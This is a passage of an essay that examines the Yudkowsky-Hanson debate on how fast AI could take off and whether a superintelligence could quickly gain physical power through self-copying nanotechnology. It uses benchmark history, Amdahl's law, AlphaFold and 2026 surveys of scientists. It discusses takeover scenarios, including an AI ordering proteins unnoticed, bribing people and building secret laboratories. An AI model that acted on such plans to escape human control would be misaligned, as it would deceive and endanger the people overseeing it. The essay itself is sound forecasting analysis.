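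The comparable results in mathematics and programming are more recent. In October 2021 OpenAI reported that its system solved 55% of a set of school word problems, while a small group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. In programming, DeepMind's AlphaCode did about as well as the median entrant in online contests in February 2022. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved eleven.

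| Skill | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Superhuman, 1994 | 38 years |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Superhuman, 2006 | 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| Image recognition | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |
| School and contest mathematics | Child of nine to twelve, 2021 | Olympiad gold medallist, 2025 | Under 4 years |
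| Contest programming | Median entrant, 2022 | Better than the best team, 2025 | 3½ years |

These figures are rough. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that developers test some programs only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs passed beginners. The last three rows also cover only part of the human range. Professional research is harder than the Olympiad, and programming contest problems, unlike most programming work, are short and have clear answers. Still, the time to cross the human range has fallen from decades to a few years, though three years is about 150 times as long as a week.

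A single program can cross the range of human skill much faster than the field as a whole. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero trained for only three days and then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, the year before. Yudkowsky cited it that year as support for his side of the debate with Hanson. It is the clearest real example of a crossing that took days, but DeepMind first had to find the training method, decades after people began writing Go programs. AlphaGo Zero could also play almost five million practice games against itself because a computer can play and score a game of Go in seconds, whereas an AI researcher can't practise large training runs that way.

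The table also shows that AI reaches human level at different times in different skills. The superhuman chess programs of 2006, for example, could not read a newspaper. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against treating intelligence as a single linear quantity, and warns that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. If so, there is no single point at which AI passes human level, and its weakest necessary skill may hold it back for years after the others have become superhuman.

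In December 2008, Yudkowsky described a scenario in which programmers push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability. The AI does many tasks well and may use huge amounts of hardware, but cannot really improve itself. He thought this less likely than a sudden rise and wrote that it would count against him "to some degree" if it happened. Language models have developed much like this since 2020. He ruled out only that such an AI would keep improving smoothly past the cleverest people without ever understanding itself well enough to take off.

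### The chimpanzee comparison

The second argument was that ability may rise steeply near the human level. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky observed that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have similar brain anatomy, yet only humans have built a technological civilisation. If modest changes to a brain made such a difference, there may be a threshold at which a mind suddenly becomes far more capable. He compared crossing it to adding the last gear to a machine, which then becomes much more powerful.

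He called this "only a light suggestion". Humans and chimpanzees diverged long enough ago for many adaptations to accumulate, so the gap could be the sum of many steps. He also saw that the last gear could not be taken literally. Natural selection can't build a machine around a part that does not exist yet, because every ancestor had to survive with the brain it had.

If there was a decisive change, nobody knows what it was. Yudkowsky suggested that it might have been the brain's ability to model or control itself, and one reader suggested language. Yudkowsky also suggested motivation, since more curious animals might use the same brainpower in more useful ways. He noted that in this case an AI's development would not show the same jump, because developers could make the AI curious from the start. It would then be more effective at an earlier stage than our ancestors were.

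Brain size explains part of the difference. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, a human's cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, would cover four sheets of typing paper if flattened, a chimpanzee's would cover one sheet, and a rat's would cover a postage stamp. The article considers size alone an incomplete explanation. Yudkowsky argued that evolution had not met diminishing returns, because it had needed a brain only four times as large, not a thousand times. Hanson thought a factor of four was far from enough to show this.

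Yudkowsky later read the evidence more cautiously. *New report*, which announced his 2013 paper on the intelligence explosion, treats the growth of the brain as a sign that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful to our ancestors, presumably because its wiring had improved. On this reading, this growth does not directly measure how much intelligence a larger brain provides.

A more serious objection is that much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from culture. People with brains like ours have existed for some 300,000 years and lived by hunting and gathering for nearly all of that time. This fits Yudkowsky's own point that knowledge kept growing while brains barely changed. *How minimal is our intelligence?* is about how far the timing of civilisation depended on intelligence and how far on other things, and begins with Ur, which was still a trading village 6,000 years ago.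 Comparing a chimpanzee with the people who landed on the Moon therefore means comparing one animal's brain with the accumulated work of thousands of generations.

Chimpanzees had just as long to accumulate culture and accumulated very little, so human brains must differ in some way that makes culture possible. That supports the idea of a threshold, but the growth that followed it took tens of thousands of years. An AI might repeat such growth much faster because it runs on electronics, but that is a separate argument. Language models have also absorbed much of human culture before reaching human level.

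Even if AI followed the course of evolution, the comparison would suggest a takeoff of months rather than days. Animals have had nervous systems for roughly 600 million years, and the human line separated from the chimpanzee line about six million years ago, or 1% of that time. AI research began in earnest about seventy years ago, and 1% of that is more than eight months.

Later arguments for a fast takeoff often do not assume a threshold. Forethought states that its analysis of a software explosion does not depend on any discontinuous jump in AI capabilities.

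### The keyhole

Yudkowsky's third argument, in "Hard Takeoff", was that if an AI uses each improvement to find the next, the improvements should either run out quickly or accelerate sharply. A slow takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, a narrow possibility that he compared to a keyhole.

He ridiculed the idea of a slow takeoff as a fairy tale. He argued that its believers had to suppose that an AI would find the easy improvements first, and that later ones would become harder in just the way needed to keep progress smooth, even when the AI acquired more hardware or began to redesign itself. He also wondered why anyone would expect improvement to become seriously difficult at or below human level rather than far above it.

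*Why AI may not foom* points out that Yudkowsky repeatedly used the nuclear chain reaction as a model. A working nuclear power station is a counterexample based on the same physics. Each splitting of an atom causes almost exactly one more on average, and the reaction continues steadily for months. It stays steady because, in most reactors, the reaction weakens as the fuel heats up, and operators use control rods to correct any remaining imbalance.

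Economic growth also leads to more growth, because people use machines to make more machines, yet the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for decades. Hanson wrote that dozens of factors usually speed one another up and together produce ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. He counted at most three such jumps in human history. As with the chip argument, he complained that Yudkowsky's model left out most of these factors.

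His favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and so on. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, decades before most people used them. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up, while its ideas spread slowly through the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky replied that this loop was "insufficiently recursive", because better tools left the engineers' brains unchanged.

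That reply explains why Engelbart's project didn't explode, but it does not show that an AI's progress must be either explosive or negligible. In the growth equation from "Hard Takeoff", with proportional returns, a thousandfold gain takes between one and a hundred years if the initial growth rate is between 7% and 690% a year. With the explosive returns considered earlier, the range is 1% to 100%. Each range spans a factor of a hundred, so the keyhole for a slow takeoff is fairly large.

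Returns may also change as an AI improves. A reader in *seq rerun ai go foom*, a later discussion of the debate, thought each step up in intelligence would probably require a harder insight than the last. Yudkowsky conceded that progress might look like steady exponential growth over short enough periods, because even a single mind would shift its effort to the improvements with the best return. If the easiest improvements keep changing, these shifts can keep growth smooth without anyone planning it.

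### Missing the human timescale

Yudkowsky also compared timescales with temperatures in his reply to Phil, the reader who asked how he could rule out a six-month FOOM. Most of the universe is far too hot or too cold for people. Likewise, he wrote, an AI would probably be either so slow that it seemed stuck or so fast that nobody could respond.

In "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.", a post of 9 December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that "an AI will not improve at a human pace" is an antiprediction, a claim that sounds bold but only denies something unlikely. He presented it as being as safe as telling a lottery player that he won't win, which may startle a man who thinks his chance is fifty-fifty because he will either win or lose.

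Yudkowsky measured time in the steps of a two-gigahertz processor. A week is about 10<sup>15</sup> steps and a century about 10<sup>19</sup>. He considered this a narrow range, so he thought a takeoff would probably last less than a week or more than a century. He admitted that this was "a pretty naive version" of the argument.

The reasoning assigns the same probability to every tenfold range of durations, so a takeoff of one to ten hours is as likely as one of 100 to 1,000 years. The result depends on where the scale starts and ends. The table uses three choices, including the Planck time, the shortest interval with a clear meaning in current physics.

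| Possible durations | Under a week | A week to a century | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck time to the age of the universe | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| One processor step to the age of the universe | 56% | 14% | 30% |
| One hour to 1,000 years | 32% | 54% | 14% |

The top rows favour a fast takeoff mainly because they include absurdly short takeoffs. No AI could become superhuman in a billionth of a second, because it would have time for only a couple of instructions. With more realistic limits, the human timescale is the most likely. Hanson said the talk of vast scales made him feel like the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how big the universe is.

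Yudkowsky argued against the slow half of his prediction by saying that if one AI needed more than a century, a faster one would overtake it. This assumes that somebody can build a faster one, but how fast AIs can improve is the point in dispute. Two days later, he allowed for a two-year takeoff, which is about 10<sup>17</sup> steps, in the middle of the range he had called a small target.

The comparison with temperature also leaves out human control. Most of the universe is too hot or too cold to live in, but most houses are comfortable because people heat and cool them. Similarly, developers plan training runs to finish within weeks or months because they have budgets and competitors. An AI that took over this work might abandon their schedule, but Phil pointed out that it would start out following it.

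### Many routes to the same conclusion

The fourth argument combines the others. In the same post, Yudkowsky wrote that several things could each cause a hard takeoff, so a hard takeoff could be likely even if each one was doubtful on its own. He summarized three of them in slogans short enough for a T-shirt. In the first, he asked what happens when computers do the research that makes computers faster. In the second, he said that humans are so similar to chimpanzees, and so much more powerful, that the upward slope must be steep. In the third, he noted that human brains are only four times as large as chimpanzees' and asked readers to imagine an AI that suddenly gained a thousand times as much computing power.

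Listing alternatives can make a speaker sound unsure, even though it is more likely that at least one of them is true than that any particular one is. Yudkowsky quoted the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who observed that lawyers rarely tell a jury that the defendant killed either for money, out of jealousy, or to avenge a missed promotion.

Extra routes help more when they can fail separately. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so the chance that at least one works is 66%. If all three instead need the same premise, which has a 40% chance of being true, and each then independently has a 75% chance of working, each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only 39%. Adding two more routes that need the same premise would raise that chance by less than one percentage point.

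Yudkowsky claimed only that his three reasons were separate "to some extent". Two of them use the same comparison between humans and chimpanzees, so both are weaker if culture explains most of the gap between the species. All three also depend on greater ability or more hardware quickly producing further improvements. If each improvement requires a two-month training run, none of the three reasons leads to a takeoff lasting days.

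Counting routes can also support a slow takeoff. Long training runs, slow experiments, a shortage of chips or tasks that still need people could each stretch a takeoff to months. If each had an independent 30% chance of doing so, the chance that none would is 24%. These obstacles may not be independent either, since an AI clever enough to get around one might get around the others. Counting routes is therefore little help in predicting takeoff speed until someone has worked out what the routes have in common.

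Hanson objected to the routes themselves, arguing in a post called "Test Near, Apply Far" that it is far too easy to invent new theories about the distant future. He said researchers should first test a theory on familiar cases, where they have plenty of evidence. For example, a theory of how Einstein made his great discoveries should also explain more ordinary insights. Hanson preferred models of economic growth that hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking against data.

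Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas tested beforehand. Hanson accepted that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. Yudkowsky also pointed out that familiar data can fit several theories that make different predictions about the future. For instance, the steady improvement of computer chips might depend on time, on rising investment or on how much thinking the engineers do. These theories give similar forecasts while the engineers are human, but very different ones once the engineers are AIs.

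Yudkowsky asked which tested theory could predict how chips would have developed if computers had been able to run human-level researchers from 1970. Hanson offered his own paper on economic growth with machine intelligence, which he called an early and crude attempt. Yudkowsky objected that it did not cover minds that think faster than people, and asked how many new assumptions could be added to a standard model before it too counted as untested. Hanson had no exact limit, but his demand for testing still matters to the argument from many routes, because several untested theories by the same person may all be wrong through a shared mistake.

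## From fast thinking to physical power

All the reasons so far concern how quickly an AI could get better at thinking. An AI that became superhuman overnight would still be a program in a data centre, and people would still supply its electricity, repair its machines and carry out its orders. To transform the world within days, it would also need a quick way to make and move things without human help.

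In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky used the term "rapid infrastructure" for a means of acting on the world quickly and on a large scale. He considered ordinary industry too slow because mines and factories take years to build. He chose molecular nanotechnology because very small machines can work very fast and atoms are ready-made, identical parts from which the machines could build more of themselves. He wrote that once the AI had such machines, events would happen on its timescale rather than a human one.

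The American engineer Eric Drexler worked out the idea in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Ordinary chemistry makes molecules by letting vast numbers of smaller ones collide under the right conditions. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, compares this to shaking a bag of Lego bricks. Drexler proposed machines that would place each atom according to a design. Ribosomes in living cells do something similar when they follow genetic instructions to build proteins one link at a time. Drexler thought that machines made of stiffer materials, such as diamond, could do much more. One of his designs is a set of gears with about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as a molecule of haemoglobin.

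Self-copying machines make a timescale of days conceivable. Some algae double in number in less than a day, and Drexler calculated that machines could double every hour. A millionth of a gram of such machines would need fifty doublings to become a thousand tonnes. That would take about two days at one doubling an hour, or seven weeks at one a day, if materials and energy never ran short. But the doubling can't start until someone builds the first working machine, which nobody has done.

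### A couple of days, or about a week

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky assumed that the Singularity Institute would set up a small, cheap laboratory in its basement for the AI beforehand, because an AI only somewhat above human level might have trouble renting one unnoticed. He expected full molecular nanotechnology to take "a couple of days" with that equipment, with a minimum of a couple of hours and a maximum of a couple of weeks. He gave no calculation for these figures. He added that he was not a nanotechnology expert and "could be totally off base".

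In the 2006 chapter, the AI uses other people's laboratories. It first solves the protein folding problem, which means predicting a protein's shape from the sequence of its parts. It then designs proteins that assemble themselves into a crude machine, orders them from commercial suppliers, and uses the crude machine to make better machines. Yudkowsky imagined that this would take about a week once the AI could solve protein folding. Laboratory work and delivery would take up most of the week, and the thinking would take almost no time because he assumed a mind a million times faster than a person's.

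He said he had merely thought up this chain of events, and argued that a mind with thousands of subjective years to spend on the problem would find a better way. If one path was blocked, it would try another, as an intruder combines several small weaknesses to take over a computer. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who finds a fault in one step, but it supports a timescale of a week only if some route that short exists.

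Michael Anissimov, also at the Institute, was just as confident. In *Building the Everything Machine*, he bet that smarter-than-human minds would progress towards tiny factories much faster than people could. He thought it hard to put any limit on how fast superintelligence could change the world once it had self-copying machines.

### Factories, cells and other people

Hanson doubted that advanced manufacturing could be done on a small scale. In "Whither Manufacturing?", a December 2008 post in the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection, he pointed out that large plants can often produce goods more cheaply than small ones. For bulk materials, output grows with a plant's volume, but machinery costs grow more like its surface area, so eight times the output costs only about four times as much. Manufacturers often don't know exactly how they achieve their quality, so an AI could not simply look it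 up. The more production depended on big plants, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needed in secret.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI with good social skills could invent excuses or pay bribes, and that ribosomes were already fairly general factories. Hanson answered that this showed how extreme an intelligence the scenario assumed, since a week-old machine that had done nothing in the outside world except order a few proteins would know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than everyone else's.

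At a live debate in 2011, an audience member objected that an AI would have to deal with people at their speed and that factories take a long time to build, however fast their designer thinks. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine two aliens watching the first humans. One alien dismisses human intelligence because brains can't control ribosomes, so people can't use it to grow new limbs or spit venom. Yet humans built factories of a different kind, far faster than evolution had produced ribosomes. Yudkowsky's point was that an AI might likewise bypass human industry.

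The story is a fair warning against assuming that a new kind of mind must use existing tools. It gives no reason to expect a takeoff to last only days, since people made stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years before they built any factories. Yudkowsky based his figure on the three-day delivery time for proteins, and said that ordering them was the cleverest route he could think of. Hanson agreed that a machine with as much mental capacity as the rest of civilisation could do a great deal, but he asked how it would get that capacity.

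The technology writer Kevin Kelly called the underlying mistake "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. Kelly quoted an even shorter timeline than Yudkowsky's, in which an AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding a few hours later and receives its proteins after two days. He answered that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers. Someone has to do experiments, which have to wait for living cells to grow and die. Simulated cells can run faster, but scientists still have to check them against real ones.

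### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. In the earlier programming example, an AI that wrote code fifty times faster finished the whole job only about four times faster, because its tests still took ten minutes.

Amdahl's law gives the general rule:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being accelerated, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If 90% of a project is thinking and the thinking runs a million times faster, the total speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.0000009), or just under ten. A mind only a hundred times faster than a person would already make the project about nine times as fast, so increasing the speed of thought from a hundredfold to a millionfold adds little.

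Suppose human engineers would need thirty years to develop molecular nanotechnology. The table shows how long the work would take if thinking became a million times faster and nothing else changed.

| Share of the thirty years spent thinking | Total speed-up | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 15 years |
| 90% | 10 times | 3 years |
| 99% | 100 times | 3½ months |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 11 days |
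| 99.99% | 9,900 times | 27 hours |

For the project to finish in a week, experiments, construction and waiting would have to make up less than 0.07% of the time it would take humans. Few real projects come close to that. In January 2020, Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of a covid-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, thanks to years of research on related viruses. Manufacturing and trials took another eleven months before American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, so a mind that designed it instantly would have saved at most two days.

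### Fewer experiments

Amdahl's law treats the slow part of a job as fixed, but a better thinker might shrink it. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists several ways to do this. An AI might find the answer in existing data, replace a slow test with a quick one, or run many tests at once and separate the results afterwards. It might also skip the test and build a device that works no matter which of its ten best guesses is right.

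If better planning made nine out of ten experiments unnecessary, the project that is 90% thinking would take about three and a half months instead of three years. But to finish it in a week, the AI would have to cut the three years of physical work by a factor of more than 150.

Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples fall well short of that. They cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and did most of the mapping in its last two years. A laboratory can now read a person's genome in about a day, but people took decades to develop the methods for this, partly by building instruments and trying them out. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention space probes, which engineers get right with very few launches because each launch is so expensive. They do this partly by testing the components on the ground for years.

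Their best example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers tested it during a 1919 eclipse by measuring how the Sun bent starlight, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful physicists could already tell it was right because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. It also supports them that Einstein, who in 1911 had predicted only half the correct bending, had corrected the figure by 1915 by improving his theory, before anyone had measured the effect. However, gravity follows a small set of equations, while the behaviour of a new protein depends on a large number of particular facts, many of which nobody has measured.

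The evidence would be stronger if people or AIs had a record of inventing entirely new kinds of machine that worked on the first or second attempt, or if the best researchers were known to need only a small fraction of the experiments that average ones do. Accurate simulations could also replace experiments. Physicists know the laws that govern molecules, but no existing computer comes close to calculating their exact consequences for a protein in water, so programmers use approximations and check them in the laboratory.

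### After protein folding

The 2006 timetable begins when an AI can solve protein folding, and something close to that has now happened. In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a standard blind test about as accurately as experiments could. Pushmeet Kohli, in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, calls protein folding a grand challenge that AlphaFold solved. According to *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), a Google DeepMind essay, finding one structure by experiment can take years and cost about $100,000. AlphaFold's database offers 200 million predicted structures for free.

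Nobody has yet developed molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that can build other machines atom by atom. Researchers can move single atoms with the tip of a microscope, as IBM did in 1989 to spell out its name in xenon atoms. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critique of Yudkowsky's scenario, examines this experimental work with help from Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham.

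This counts against the timetable because Yudkowsky had assumed that once protein folding was solved, little besides ordering and delivery would take much time. Laboratories can now predict protein structures well and order proteins commercially, but they still don't know how to build his machines. AlphaFold's success also fits poorly with the idea that thought can replace experiments, because it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over some fifty years. But it does show how much a program can extract from existing data, and it has saved biologists many experiments.

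The test is not decisive, because AlphaFold only predicts structures, while Yudkowsky was describing a fast, general intelligence that could also plan every later step. Predicting the shape of a natural protein is also easier than designing new proteins that fit together into a working machine. Protein design programs have improved greatly, but their users still make and test many candidates. Few people have been trying to build Drexler's machines, so the lack of progress may partly reflect a lack of effort.

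### Where science waits in 2026

Scientists now use AI widely enough that researchers can study which parts of their work it speeds up. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a forty-hour week, that would let them do about a fifth more work. But many said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones.

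Peter Hall covered the same study for Scientific American in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), emphasising how much less AI was helping in the laboratory. Annelies Gamble interviewed Codreanu for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) and described a gap between what scientists can predict or design and what they can validate. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question AI agents raise for science funders and policymakers.

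Part of the explanation is that scientists use AI largely for reading and writing. These tasks accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Even so, 98% of the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

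These findings fit Amdahl's law, but they come from AI that assists human scientists. A growing backlog of untested hypotheses shows that generating them has become easier relative to testing them. It doesn't show how many of them a superhuman scientist would need to test, since such a scientist might see at once that most were wrong.

Recent forecasts of very fast progress allow more time for AIs to gain physical power than Yudkowsky did. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that growth in physical production will start after the intelligence explosion and will be slower at first. In this forecast, AIs first direct human workers, then run robot factories, and only then develop nanotechnology. Forethought thinks the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra,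 who expects technologies such as molecular nanotechnology "a year or two" after superhuman AIs take over research.

Epoch AI complains that almost nobody has worked out how long it would take even a vast number of expert AIs to develop a particular technology. The one public attempt it knows of is by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

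### How many attempts?

Parts of the short timetable have support that doesn't depend on a superhuman AI. Suppliers could deliver proteins in about three days, and living things show that tiny machines can multiply within hours. But Yudkowsky had no estimate of how many rounds of trial and error the AI would need before its first machine worked.

At three days a round, a week leaves time for only two rounds. Twenty rounds, each depending on the result of the last, would take two months, and a hundred would take ten months. Yudkowsky's figure of a week therefore assumes that the AI gets nearly everything right on the first or second attempt. His only evidence for this was the supposition that the AI would be intelligent enough, so he assumed the ability he needed to establish. The "couple of days" in the plan of 2000 has even less support, since it does not come from any sequence of steps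 with known durations.

Yudkowsky and Soares still hold a similar view. On their website, they say their best guess is that developing nanotechnology is mostly a thinking problem and that the testing need not take very long. They add that their book does not depend on this guess, and that its takeover story does not involve a general ability to build things atom by atom. Without that ability, an AI would have to work through existing laboratories, factories and people for a while, and wait for them.
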